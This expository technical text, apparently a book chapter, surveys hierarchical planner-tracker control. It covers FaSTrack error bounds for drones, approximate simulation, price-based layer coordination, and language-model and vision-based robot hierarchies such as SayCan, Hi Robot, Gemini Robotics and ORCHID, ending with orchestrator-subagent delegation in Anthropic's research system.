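Learned managers and workers can find good subgoals, but nothing limits how far a worker may stray from one. A drone flying between walls needs such a limit, and *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one before takeoff. Its planner treats the drone as a moving point and finds a path for it, and its tracker uses a full model of the drone to follow that point. The limit is the greatest distance that can open up between the drone and the point, and the planner keeps its path at least that far from every obstacle.

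Engineers often guess how large a safety margin to add around obstacles. In a longer paper also titled *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) note that such a margin may help but comes with no guarantee.

### Two models of one drone

The drone in the 2017 simulation is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The planner models it as a point with three coordinates that can move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis and change direction instantly.

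The tracker's model has ten numbers: three for position, three for velocity, two for tilt, and two for how fast each tilt is changing. The tracker can command a tilt of at most 10 degrees, and wind can shift the drone at up to 0.1 m/s along each axis. Only the tracker's model includes the wind, so engineers can use a fast planner that doesn't model disturbances.

### The pursuit game

To find the largest possible error, Herbert and colleagues model the flight as a chase in which the tracker minimizes its distance from the point, while the point and the wind maximize it. This worst-case assumption covers every path the planner might choose, even though a real planner wouldn't deliberately move the point away from the tracker.

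The calculation uses only the drone's state relative to the point, written r. For each r, it finds

V(r) = the largest distance that ever occurs if both sides play as well as possible

A simpler chase along a line illustrates good play. Suppose the point moves at 0.5 m/s and can reverse instantly, while the vehicle can change its velocity by at most 2 m/s each second. If the vehicle is level with the point when it reverses, the vehicle takes half a second to match the new velocity and ends up 0.25 metres away. The vehicle does better to trail the point by 0.125 metres, because after a reversal it passes the point and ends up only 0.125 metres away on the other side.

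No strategy can guarantee an error below 0.125 metres. To keep up with the point, the vehicle must at some moment travel at 0.5 m/s or more. If the point reverses at that moment, the vehicle shifts by at least 0.25 metres relative to it, so the error must be at least half that at the start or end of the shift. If a wind of up to 0.1 m/s can also reverse, the smallest error bound that the vehicle can guarantee rises to 0.18 metres.

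Solving the game on a ten-dimensional grid would take far too much computation, so Herbert and colleagues split it into three smaller games, one for each axis. The quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, which takes time. The computed bound on its tracking error is 0.81 metres along each axis, provided it starts exactly at the point it is tracking.

The drone can never leave this region if it follows its optimal strategy. V(r) is the largest distance reached from r onward, and the future from any later state is only part of that future, so V can't rise along the way. If the point's motion or the wind is less adverse than the worst case, V still can't rise, and it may fall.

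Sometimes the vehicle can't keep up with the point. If the point moves at 0.5 m/s and the vehicle manages only 0.45 m/s against the wind, the gap can grow by 5 centimetres every second without limit. For these cases, Chen and colleagues use a bound that grows over time by a known amount, so the planner can still make safe plans for a limited period.

### Why larger obstacles make the plan safe

During the flight, the system repeats these steps:

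1. The drone senses the obstacles near it.
2. The system enlarges each obstacle by the error bound in every direction.
3. The planner finds a path for the point around the enlarged obstacles.
4. The tracker follows the point. Near the edge of the permitted error it must use the controller from the pursuit game, but elsewhere it can use any controller, such as one that saves fuel.

The planner never sends the point inside an enlarged obstacle, so the point is always farther from the actual obstacle than the error bound. The drone always stays within the error bound of the point, so it can't touch the obstacle.

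The drone also has to detect obstacles early enough. Herbert and colleagues require a sensing range of twice the error bound plus the longest step the planner can take. At 0.5 m/s with one step every 0.1 seconds, the longest step is 0.05 metres, so the required range is 2 × 0.81 + 0.05 = 1.67 metres. The simulated sensor had a range of 2 metres. The drone crossed a space with unknown obstacles and stayed within its error bound. Each round of calculation took about 25 milliseconds, of which the tracker needed about 5 because it only looked up the solution of the game in a table.

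### A gap that the planner can't use

To keep the guarantee, the planner must rule out some routes that the drone could physically take. Suppose the error bound is 0.3 metres and the drone has a radius of 0.1 metres. The 2017 calculation treats the drone as a point, so the planner must add the radius to the bound and enlarge each obstacle by 0.4 metres. It then treats a 0.5-metre gap between two walls as blocked, although the drone is only 0.2 metres wide.

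Even a path through the exact middle of the gap would leave only 0.15 metres between the drone and each wall. The tracker is guaranteed to keep the drone within 0.3 metres of the path, so the drone could stay within that bound and still crash. If the way round is 6 metres longer, the detour adds 12 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

This loss occurs at the interface between the planner and the tracker. Each command means "stay within 0.3 metres of this path", and no such command takes the drone safely through the gap. A single controller with the full model could slow down and fly through, but the planner has no command for greater precision.

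The error bound depends on the two models and not on the map, so the designer knows before the drone flies that the planner will treat every gap narrower than 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 metres as closed. The time lost depends on where the gaps turn out to be.

A slower planner would let the drone through more gaps. In the windless chase along a line, halving the point's speed to 0.25 m/s cuts the error from 0.125 metres to about 0.03. But the drone would then also fly slowly where it has plenty of room.

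### Approximate simulation

An engineer doesn't have to solve a pursuit game to get a bound. Girard and Pappas (2009), in *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation*, use a simulation function, which assigns a number to each pair of states of the full and simple systems. It must meet two conditions:

- The number is at least as large as the distance between the two systems' outputs, such as their positions.
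- Whenever the number exceeds a level set by the size of the planner's commands, it falls.

The distance can then never exceed that level or the number's starting value, whichever is larger.

Suppose a vehicle flies towards the planner's point at 2 m/s for every metre between them. The point moves at up to 0.5 m/s. At a distance of 0.25 metres the vehicle also flies at 0.5 m/s, so it keeps up, and at any greater distance it gains on the point. The distance therefore works as a simulation function, and the bound is 0.25 metres.

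In *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020) point out that the standard theory leaves out disturbances, and they extend it to include them. In the example, a headwind of 0.1 m/s means the vehicle has to fly at 0.6 m/s to keep up. It does so at a distance of 0.3 metres, the bound assumed for the gap between the walls.

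Any function that meets the conditions gives a valid bound, though the bound may be larger than necessary. The hard part is finding such a function, along with a simple system that the full one can follow and a rule that turns the planner's commands into the vehicle's. *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2008) gives a procedure for linear systems, whose motion is determined by sums of fixed multiples of their state and commands. *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) shows how to construct the simple system and the rule for some nonlinear ones. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) addresses the problem that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary, which limits how well the vehicle can perform.

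### Learning the bound

*Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) solves the same pursuit game with a neural network instead of a grid, which helps when the model has many dimensions.

Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, train the tracker and its error bound together. One network controls the vehicle, and another computes a number that measures the tracking error. Whenever this number is 1 or more, it must fall under every permitted planner command and disturbance, so if it starts below 1, it stays there. During training, they also try to shrink the region of errors where the number is below 1, so that the planner loses as little space as possible.

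Li and colleagues first train the tracker to imitate a slower controller that plans several steps ahead. A solver then searches for a counterexample, a combination of error, command and disturbance that breaks the rule. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If it finds none, the bound holds within the region searched, up to the solver's numerical precision. The procedure also stops after a set number of rounds and returns its latest tracker even if counterexamples remain, so the bound is guaranteed only if the last search found none.

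Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two models of a car and on the quadrotor from the 2017 paper, with the same limits on speed, tilt and wind. The quadrotor stayed within its learned bound and avoided the obstacles. Earlier methods that searched for the tracker and the bound together usually required the equations of motion to be polynomials, but this one also works with more general equations. They haven't yet tried it on a real robot.

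### Margins that shrink with the error

FaSTrack keeps the same margin around the point even when the drone is tracking it perfectly. Other designs use the current tracking error instead. Liu and Mallada (2025) describe the usual arrangement in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*. The upper layer reads the vehicle's real state, reduces it to the few variables in the simple model and chooses a command that is safe for that model. The lower layer then makes the full vehicle follow the command.

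*Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) gives conditions under which the full vehicle is safe too. Suppose the upper layer lets a drone approach a wall at no more than 1 m/s for each metre that remains. The drone's real velocity differs from the command at first, but the tracker reduces this error at a rate of 5 per second. The drone will not hit the wall if

distance to the wall ≥ velocity error / (5 − 1)

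With an error of 0.4 m/s, the drone has to start at least 0.1 metres from the wall. This margin shrinks to zero as the error does. But the guarantee covers only some starting states, and the tracker has to keep reducing the error, which a steady wind could prevent.

Each extra layer adds another margin to the total. *Constructive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Underactuated Systems* (2026) covers vehicles such as quadrotors, which can't push themselves directly in every direction. It inserts an imaginary vehicle without this limitation between the simple model and the real vehicle, and subtracts a separate margin for each of the two tracking steps.

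*Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (2026) proves that for some mechanical systems, the shape of the space rules out any simple velocity model that is both safe and possible to track. Better tracking can't fix such a design, so an engineer has to change the safe region or the simple model.

### Deriving both layers from one problem

In all of these designs, the engineer decides in advance to have a planner and a tracker. Matni and colleagues instead derived the layers for their wheeled robot from a single optimisation problem. Suppose a drone should fly 10 metres along a line to take a photograph. If it stops at x metres, the penalty is (10 − x)² for lost picture quality plus x² for energy used. The total penalty is lowest at 5 metres, where it is 25 + 25 = 50.

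To split the problem, make two copies of the distance. The planner chooses r, the tracker chooses x, and the two must agree:

minimise (10 − r)² + x², subject to r = x

Without the last condition, the planner would choose 10 metres because it optimises only for the picture. A tracker that followed the plan exactly would fly the 10 metres at a total cost of 100. A 5-metre plan would have had a total cost of 50, so the extra 50 is loss in choosing.

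A multiplier, which works as a price, lets the layers reach agreement. The planner pays λ for every metre it asks for, and the tracker earns λ for every metre it flies:

- The planner minimises (10 − r)² + λr, so it asks for 10 − λ/2 metres.
- The tracker minimises x² − λx, so it offers λ/2 metres.

If the planner asks for more than the tracker offers, the price goes up. Here it rises by half the disagreement each round.

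| Price λ | Planner asks for | Tracker offers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m |
| 5 | 7.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 7.5 | 6.25 m | 3.75 m | 2.5 m |
| 8.75 | 5.625 m | 4.375 m | 1.25 m |
| 10 (the limit) | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |

At a price of 10, both layers choose the distance that a single controller would choose. This works without giving the planner the energy cost or the tracker the flight's purpose.

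*Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang, Low and colleagues, 2007) developed this idea for communication networks. In its framework, each layer solves one part of a global problem, and the interfaces carry quantities such as prices. Internet congestion control already works much like this. A sender adjusts its rate to the total price along its route without information about other senders, and each link raises its price when it has too much traffic. In one version of the protocol, the price is the time that data spends waiting in queues.

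Srikanthan, Kumar and Matni (2023), in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures*, apply the method to moving vehicles. They copy the whole trajectory instead of one distance, so there is a multiplier for every coordinate at every time step. They also penalise the squared disagreement, which helps the layers converge. Each round has three steps:

1. The planner chooses a path that suits the task and respects the obstacles, but pays a penalty for departing from what the tracker last achieved.
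2. The tracker finds the motion that best follows this path, shifted by the multipliers, while keeping its control effort low.
3. The multipliers change by the remaining difference between the path and the motion.

The planner and tracker can also coordinate less closely. Matni and colleagues leave a margin for the difference between the planned and actual paths, as FaSTrack does. They assume their robot's tracking error is at most 0.05 in each direction, so on a floor that extends 1 unit from its centre, the planner would keep the path within 0.95. *A Data-Driven Approach to Synthesizing Dynamics-Aware Trajectories for Underactuated Robotic Systems* (2023) replaces the requirement that the two paths match with a penalty based on how hard each planned path would be to track. The planner can then avoid sharp turns without exchanging dual variables with the tracker.

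### When the layered solution equals the undivided one

Chiang and colleagues call the conditions under which layering loses nothing "separation theorems". Coordinating the layers through prices loses nothing if the problem is convex and meets a further condition, such as Slater's, which requires some solution to satisfy every nonlinear limit with room to spare. In a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and the quantity being minimized is no higher for the mixture than the same mixture of its values for the two solutions.

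For vehicles, Srikanthan and colleagues show that their method converges to the optimum of the undivided problem if the dynamics are linear, the costs and constraints are convex, and a condition like Slater's holds. With random noise and quadratic costs, planning for the average motion and letting the tracker correct deviations is also optimal. Both layers must solve their parts exactly and keep exchanging multipliers until they agree.

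Prices can fail to bring the planner and tracker into agreement when the problem isn't convex. Suppose the drone in the photograph example can land only on pads at 0 and 10 metres. The tracker's best choice is the first pad when the price is below 10 and the second when it is above 10. At exactly 10, both pads are equally good for the tracker, but the planner's best position is 5 metres, where there is no pad. No other price produces agreement either. A single controller would pick either pad at a cost of 100, while the highest lower bound on the cost that prices can give is 75, leaving a duality gap of 25. Flying round a pillar causes the same problem, because a path halfway between the left and right routes goes through the pillar.

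The method is only a heuristic for most real vehicles, because they are nonlinear. Srikanthan and colleagues compared it with iLQR, a standard method that solves the whole problem at once. They ran both methods from 20 random starting states per task and counted a trial as a success if the system finished within 0.5 units of its goal.

| Task | Layered method | iLQR | Average iterations (layered, iLQR) |
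|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 100% | 10% | 428, 53 |
| Driving a car-like robot to a goal | 100% | 20% | 117, 7 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 100% | 0% | 501, 5 |

Dividing the problem made good solutions easier to find here, but it took many more iterations. When the quadrotor's planner handled only position, as FaSTrack's does, the method still succeeded every time but needed about 20,000 iterations on average. The tasks were small simulations, and the method was compared only with iLQR.

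### What the guarantees assume

An error bound is guaranteed only for the model used to derive it. The 2017 quadrotor model describes a drone close to hovering, and a heavy load or a damaged rotor would make it wrong. Under the refinement condition from the Mars Polar Lander case, the bound is one of the domain facts used to prove safety. If the bound doesn't hold for the real drone, the drone can crash even though the proof is valid.

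The error bound also holds only if the disturbance stays within its stated limit. Herbert and colleagues allowed for 0.1 m/s of wind, far less than a light breeze. A higher limit gives a larger bound, which rules out more gaps between obstacles. If the wind is too strong for the tracker to keep up, there is no fixed bound.

The same bound can cover some model errors. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) combines imperfect tracking, disturbances and missing detail in the model into a single prediction error, so the designer no longer has to say where an error comes from but still has to know how large it can be.

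Finally, the guarantee covers only what the top-level objective includes. FaSTrack keeps the drone away from the obstacles it is given, which the 2017 version assumes don't move. It doesn't guarantee that the drone will reach its goal, since the enlarged obstacles may block every route. If a nesting bird isn't among the given obstacles, the drone can fly straight at it without exceeding the error bound.

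## Robots that receive their subgoals in words or images

The quadrotor's planner sends its tracker a path, and engineers can calculate how far the drone may stray from it. In many newer robots, the upper layer is a language model that sends the layer below a short phrase, such as "pick up the sponge". In others, the upper layer sends a picture of how the scene should look. Words and pictures can describe far more household tasks than a list of coordinates can, but they have no comparable error bound.

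### SayCan: what would help and what would work

A language model with no information about a robot may suggest that it clean up a spilled drink with a vacuum cleaner it doesn't have. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system called SayCan to keep the model's suggestions within the robot's abilities. Their one-armed, wheeled robot worked in an office kitchen and had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description.

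To choose the next skill, SayCan multiplies two probabilities:

score = p(description | instruction) × p(success | state, skill)

The language model computes the language score on the left, which is the probability that the skill's description comes next in a plan for the instruction. A value function estimates the chance of success on the right. In training, a skill earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so its value in a state is roughly its chance of succeeding from there. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds that skill to the plan, and the scoring repeats until "done" has the highest score.

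In this example, someone asks for a sponge when none is in view. The language scores below and the 0.9 chance of success for finding a sponge are invented. The other chances of success follow the rules that Ahn and colleagues used. They rescaled the raw values for picking things up so that 0.2 became 0 and 0.5 became 1, which turns a raw value of 0.23 into (0.23 − 0.2)/0.3 = 0.1. They fixed "put down" at 1 and "done" at 0.1.

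| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying that score by the rescaled value makes it go and find a sponge first. Once it reaches the sponge, the raw value for picking it up might rise to 0.44, which rescales to 0.8, and the robot would choose that skill next.

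The value function measures only whether a skill meets its own success criterion, much as both doors were equally good for Exit in the two-room maze. If one way of gripping the sponge made the next step harder, the value function wouldn't score that grip any lower.

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions and had people judge both the plans and the results.

| Setting | Correct plan | Task carried out |
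|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot had trained | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

Planning success was barely lower in the real kitchen than in the mock one, but the gap between planning and execution success grew from 10 to 21 percentage points. Most failures in the mock kitchen came from planning, while slightly more came from execution in the real kitchen. Without the value function, only 67 per cent of plans in the mock kitchen were correct.

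The language model caused 65 per cent of the errors. It often ended long plans too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects, and it handled negation poorly, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. However, when the researchers added skills for using drawers, the robot completed only a third of the 21 plans, even though all of them were correct.

### Robots with vision in both layers

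Newer systems replace the list of skills with free text. Their lower layer is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, divided the information between the layers like this:

| Layer | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Camera images and everything the person has asked for | A short command |
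| Lower | Camera images, the positions of the joints and gripper, and the short command | The next few movements |

The lower layer never receives the person's request. If someone asks for a sandwich and mentions an allergy to pickles, the lower layer gets only commands such as "pick up one slice of bread". The sandwich will be free of pickles only if the upper layer never issues a command to add them.

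Corrections also go through the upper layer, which chooses a new command every second and immediately when the person speaks. The robot therefore doesn't have to finish a subgoal that has stopped making sense. In one test, the robot was clearing a table and had picked up a bowl when the person told it, "that's not trash." The upper layer could see the bowl in the gripper, so it could work out what "that" meant, and the robot put the bowl back.

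To train the upper layer, Shi and colleagues recorded people operating the robots by remote control and cut the recordings into steps of one to three seconds. They used another model to generate requests that could have led to each step, such as a request for something sweet before the robot picks up a KitKat. When trained without these requests, the upper layer gave commands that fitted the scene but did not reflect what the person had ruled out.

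The researchers compared several designs on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each design. Hi Robot's commands matched the person's wishes over 40 per cent more often than those of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model in the same role. A version without layers, trained on the same data, often cleared the whole table when the person had asked it to remove only some of the items.

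In another comparison, a human expert typed the commands in place of the upper layer, and the lower layer carried them out almost flawlessly. The expert's result roughly measures V_I, the best result that the interface allows. Short commands were evidently enough for these tasks, so most of Hi Robot's remaining loss came from the upper layer choosing the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues trained the layers separately, and the upper layer gets no direct report of how well the lower one completed each command.

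### Gemini Robotics and where its failures begin

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a similar pair of models from Google DeepMind. An orchestrator reasons about the task and can use tools such as web search, and an action model moves the robot. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast. It then sends the action model an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", but does not pass on the forecast. The action model splits the instruction further in its written reasoning, first into steps of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and then into gripper movements.

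The action model can also recover from small failures itself. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model's next written thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

On eight long tasks, the action model alone made at most 44 per cent of the possible progress, while the full system often reached nearly 80 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having layers, because some of the tasks needed a web search and the action model is the smaller of the system's two models. The team's breakdown of failed subtasks is more informative. They ran the same action model under two orchestrators, a general model and one trained to reason about physical scenes.

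| Cause of failure | General orchestrator (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Specialised orchestrator (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed to complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Wrong plans and badly timed endings are both the orchestrator's errors, so they count as losses in choosing. The better orchestrator cut them from 31.5 to 13 per cent. The action model also failed less often, although it hadn't changed. Clearer instructions may have been easier to carry out, in which case some of the apparent loss in execution began in the orchestrator.

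Ending a subtask at the right moment is difficult because the scene keeps changing while the orchestrator is still computing its answer. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer orchestrator with much better video understanding. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, it is 91.3 per cent accurate at identifying when an action should end, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. It can also plan the next step while the robot is still moving. It is worse at judging partial progress, and correctly identifies which fifth of a task the robot has reached only 57.4 per cent of the time.

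The action model released alongside it, Gemini Robotics 2, had very uneven skills. A humanoid robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. The two instructions are about equally long and equally sensible, so an orchestrator can't tell from those features which is more likely to fail. It needs some estimate of what the lower layer can do, as SayCan had.

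Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. It still divides the work between a reasoning model and an action model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoid robots handled car parts with a 96 per cent success rate. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4 per cent to be difficult.

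### What a short instruction leaves out

An instruction to put an egg in a bowl doesn't specify how hard to grip the egg, how fast to move, which route to take or what to avoid on the way. The lower layer fills these gaps with behavior it learned in training. If the people who recorded the demonstrations handled eggs gently, the robot will probably do so too, even if the instruction doesn't include the word "gently".

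The loss appears when a person wants something unusual, such as a robot that works quietly because a baby is asleep in the next room. The upper layer could add "quietly" to its command, but this helps only if the lower layer has learned to connect the word with slower movements. The interface can therefore express much less than English. Hi Robot's lower layer, for example, learned mainly from labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce" and small corrections such as "move the right arm to the left".

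The order of the steps is easier to control because the upper layer sends one command at a time. But Hi Robot's upper layer chooses each command from the request and the current images, with no record of its earlier commands. If a person asked the robot to alternate between apples and eggs, it could lose track of which came next once the items it had already moved were out of sight.

Some precautions apply to nearly every task, so designers can build them in without mentioning them in each instruction. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 reasons about physical hazards while the robot is moving, which raised the rate of safe task completion by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. Wentworth and Lorell hoped for general limits like these, but a robot can't learn from them that this particular person wants the eggs moved first.

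### Turning a person's wishes into rewards at both levels

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) build such wishes into the training of both layers, so that a command doesn't have to include them. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot moves apples and eggs from a dining table to a sink. The person wants it to switch to the other kind of food after each delivery and to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

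An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action. Suppose the robot is beside the stool with empty hands and takes a step forward. The step should be penalised if the robot is going to fetch an egg, but not if it is going to fetch an apple. The state and the action are the same in both cases, so an ordinary reward has to be the same too. It also can't favour switching from one item to the other if the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last.

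Qian and colleagues therefore use two rewards:

- The upper reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the state s and the next subtask o, so it can express which subtask should come next.
- The lower reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the state, the current subtask o and the action a, so it can express how the robot should carry out that subtask.

A designer could get the same effect by adding the current and previous subtasks to the state, much as Ng and colleagues' state recorded which flags the agent had collected. The two-level form provides that information automatically.

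In their method, a language model reads the person's wishes and writes both rewards as code. The system adds these to the designer's original rewards for completing the task and its subtasks. The system writes eight versions at a time and discards any with coding errors. It trains the lower layer first and keeps the versions that still complete their subtasks, then trains the upper layer and keeps those that still complete the whole task.

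The table gives the share of the remaining agents that satisfied the wishes as well as possible while doing the task. In the rescue task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another and avoid danger zones while carrying them. In the salad task, the only wish was that the agent chop the ingredients in a certain order.

| Task | No reward for the wishes | One ordinary reward | Rewards at both levels |
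|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue supplies | 0% | 12.5% | 69% |
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Salad | 0% | 10% | 93% |

An ordinary reward can express the chopping order, but the code is complicated and the language model got it right only once. In the apple and egg task, agents with the ordinary reward scored worse on avoiding the stool (−35.2) than agents with no reward for avoiding it (−23.4). The generated code penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg, not on the way.

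Thirty people also watched videos of the rescue and salad agents without knowing how each agent was trained. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the two-level rescue agents 4.64 on average for following the wishes overall, and the others 3.46.

These results are promising, but each percentage comes from at most 24 agents. The two-level method also had an advantage because a person had already done part of the decomposition in its prompts. They listed preferences about which subtasks to choose separately from preferences about how to do them, while the prompt for the ordinary reward combined the two.

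### Finding subgoals that nobody mentioned

A reward can include only the wishes that people express, and people often leave out what they think is bound to happen. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks a robot for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they look forward to seeing. But the robot plans a route that misses the centre, using a metro the tourist doesn't know about.

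The researchers look for such wishes among bottlenecks, the states that every route to the goal passes through. If the city centre is a bottleneck in the tourist's picture of the city, the tourist has no reason to mention it. The robot doesn't know exactly what the tourist believes, so it works with a set of possible pictures:

1. It finds the bottlenecks in each picture. To test a state, it gives that state a penalty larger than the reward at the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck.
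2. It checks whether one plan can visit all the bottlenecks on the way to the goal. If so, it follows that plan and asks nothing.
3. If not, it asks first about the bottlenecks that it can't include in any plan.
4. It then chooses further questions to keep their expected number as low as possible. It stops when it has a plan that covers everything the person might still want, or learns that no such plan exists.

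Suppose the possible bottlenecks are a bridge, the city centre and a ferry port, and the port is closed. The robot asks only whether the tourist wanted to see the port. If the answer is no, it takes a route over the bridge and through the centre.

In a maze with 64 states, this method needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In a four-room grid of the same size, both approaches needed 3.2. The saving therefore depends on how many bottlenecks the robot can include without asking. The calculation took about five minutes even for these small grids.

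Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single well-chosen question and one that asked 5 or 22 questions, depending on the scenario. About 68.5 per cent preferred the robot that asked one question. The method assumes that people answer correctly, but only 68.1 per cent of the participants' answers matched the best way to carry out the task. The method also finds only states that the person expects the robot to pass through, so it wouldn't discover that the person wants the robot to move quietly.

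### Image subgoals and partners that don't match

A picture can show where every object should end up, which would take many words to describe. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) presents ORCHID, a system that uses pictures as subgoals. The planner receives an image of the starting scene and a written task, and generates a series of images leading to the finished task. The controller receives the current image and the next generated one, and moves the robot arm to make the scene match the generated image.

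Designers usually train both the planner and the controller on recordings of people operating the robot. The planner therefore learns to draw scenes that a human operator could reach but the controller may not be able to. The controller learns to reach scenes taken from real recordings, which may differ from the ones the planner draws. As a result, the two can work poorly together even when each does well in training.

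ORCHID starts with this ordinary training and then repeats three steps:

1. The planner and controller attempt many tasks together, with several tries at each.
2. The system keeps the first successful run of each task and discards the failures.
3. The planner trains on the scenes that the controller actually reached in those runs, and the controller trains on the actions it took.

Replacing the drawn scenes with the scenes the robot actually reached resembles the hindsight relabelling used with manager and worker networks, except that it uses only runs that completed the whole task.

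The main test was CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm tries to complete five tasks in a row. The original pair completed 2.69 tasks on average. After three rounds of joint training it completed 4.28, and after a longer fourth round 4.52. The best earlier system, a vision-language-action model about twice the size, completed 4.35. That model had much more data from other robots but, unlike ORCHID, didn't practise in the simulator.

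To find out how much of the gain came from a better match, Grislain and colleagues retrained each part on successful joint runs, using the same amount of data as in the original training. They then tried every combination of old and new parts.

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 2.69 | 2.86 |
| New planner | 2.45 | 2.89 |

The new planner produced images of scenes that the old controller could match more closely, but the pair completed fewer tasks. Images also leave out information, since two grips on a block can look almost the same when only one will hold. The old controller had learned its grips from human recordings, and performance rose only when the controller was changed as well.

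The new controller was better at working with its own planner but slightly worse at following subgoals from other sources. When the subgoals were true images from human recordings, it succeeded in 87.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 90.0 per cent for the old controller.

The table also shows that a better match accounts for only part of ORCHID's improvement. With equal data, retraining both parts added 0.20 tasks, and 0.17 of that came from changing the controller alone. The full method gained 1.59 tasks over three rounds, as its collection of successful runs grew.

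This growth stalls when the first pair almost never succeeds, but it can start from a low success rate. On a simpler set of block tasks, a pair trained on only ten demonstrations per task improved from 15.6 to 72.6 per cent success in ten rounds.

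## Language-model orchestrators that delegate to subagents

A language-model orchestrator splits a person's request into subtasks and writes an instruction for each one. A subagent, often another copy of the same model, then carries out one subtask with tools such as web search. The household robots in the previous section could see the kitchen, but a subagent given part of a research or programming task often has little information beyond its instruction.

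The subagent's context, the text it can draw on, initially contains only a few standing instructions and whatever the orchestrator wrote. When the subagent finishes, it returns only its answer to the orchestrator, without the searches, web pages or reasoning behind it.

The main purpose of this arrangement is to keep contexts short. Everything an agent reads stays in its context, long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and models can become less accurate as their contexts grow. A subagent can read a dozen web pages and pass back one sentence. Several subagents can also work at once.

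The orchestrator and subagent exchange plain text, so the orchestrator could pass on the whole request and everything it has learned since. But that would give up much of the saving from delegation, so it has to judge what the subagent needs. Most of the losses below come from what one agent adds or leaves out, and few from what text can't express.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the work, saves the plan to memory and starts several subagents in parallel. It reads their findings and decides whether to start more. At the end, a separate agent adds the citations.

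In Anthropic's own tests, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. It did especially well on questions that break into independent parts. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the list among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

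Some of that gain may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents uses about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

Early versions delegated badly. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. It also wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each had followed its instruction, so the loss was in choosing. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs:

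- an objective;
- a format for its answer;
- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for its task.

Here the lead agent had to write such boundaries down, although Wentworth and Lorell hoped that a subgoal would imply them. The engineers also gave the lead agent rules about effort, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

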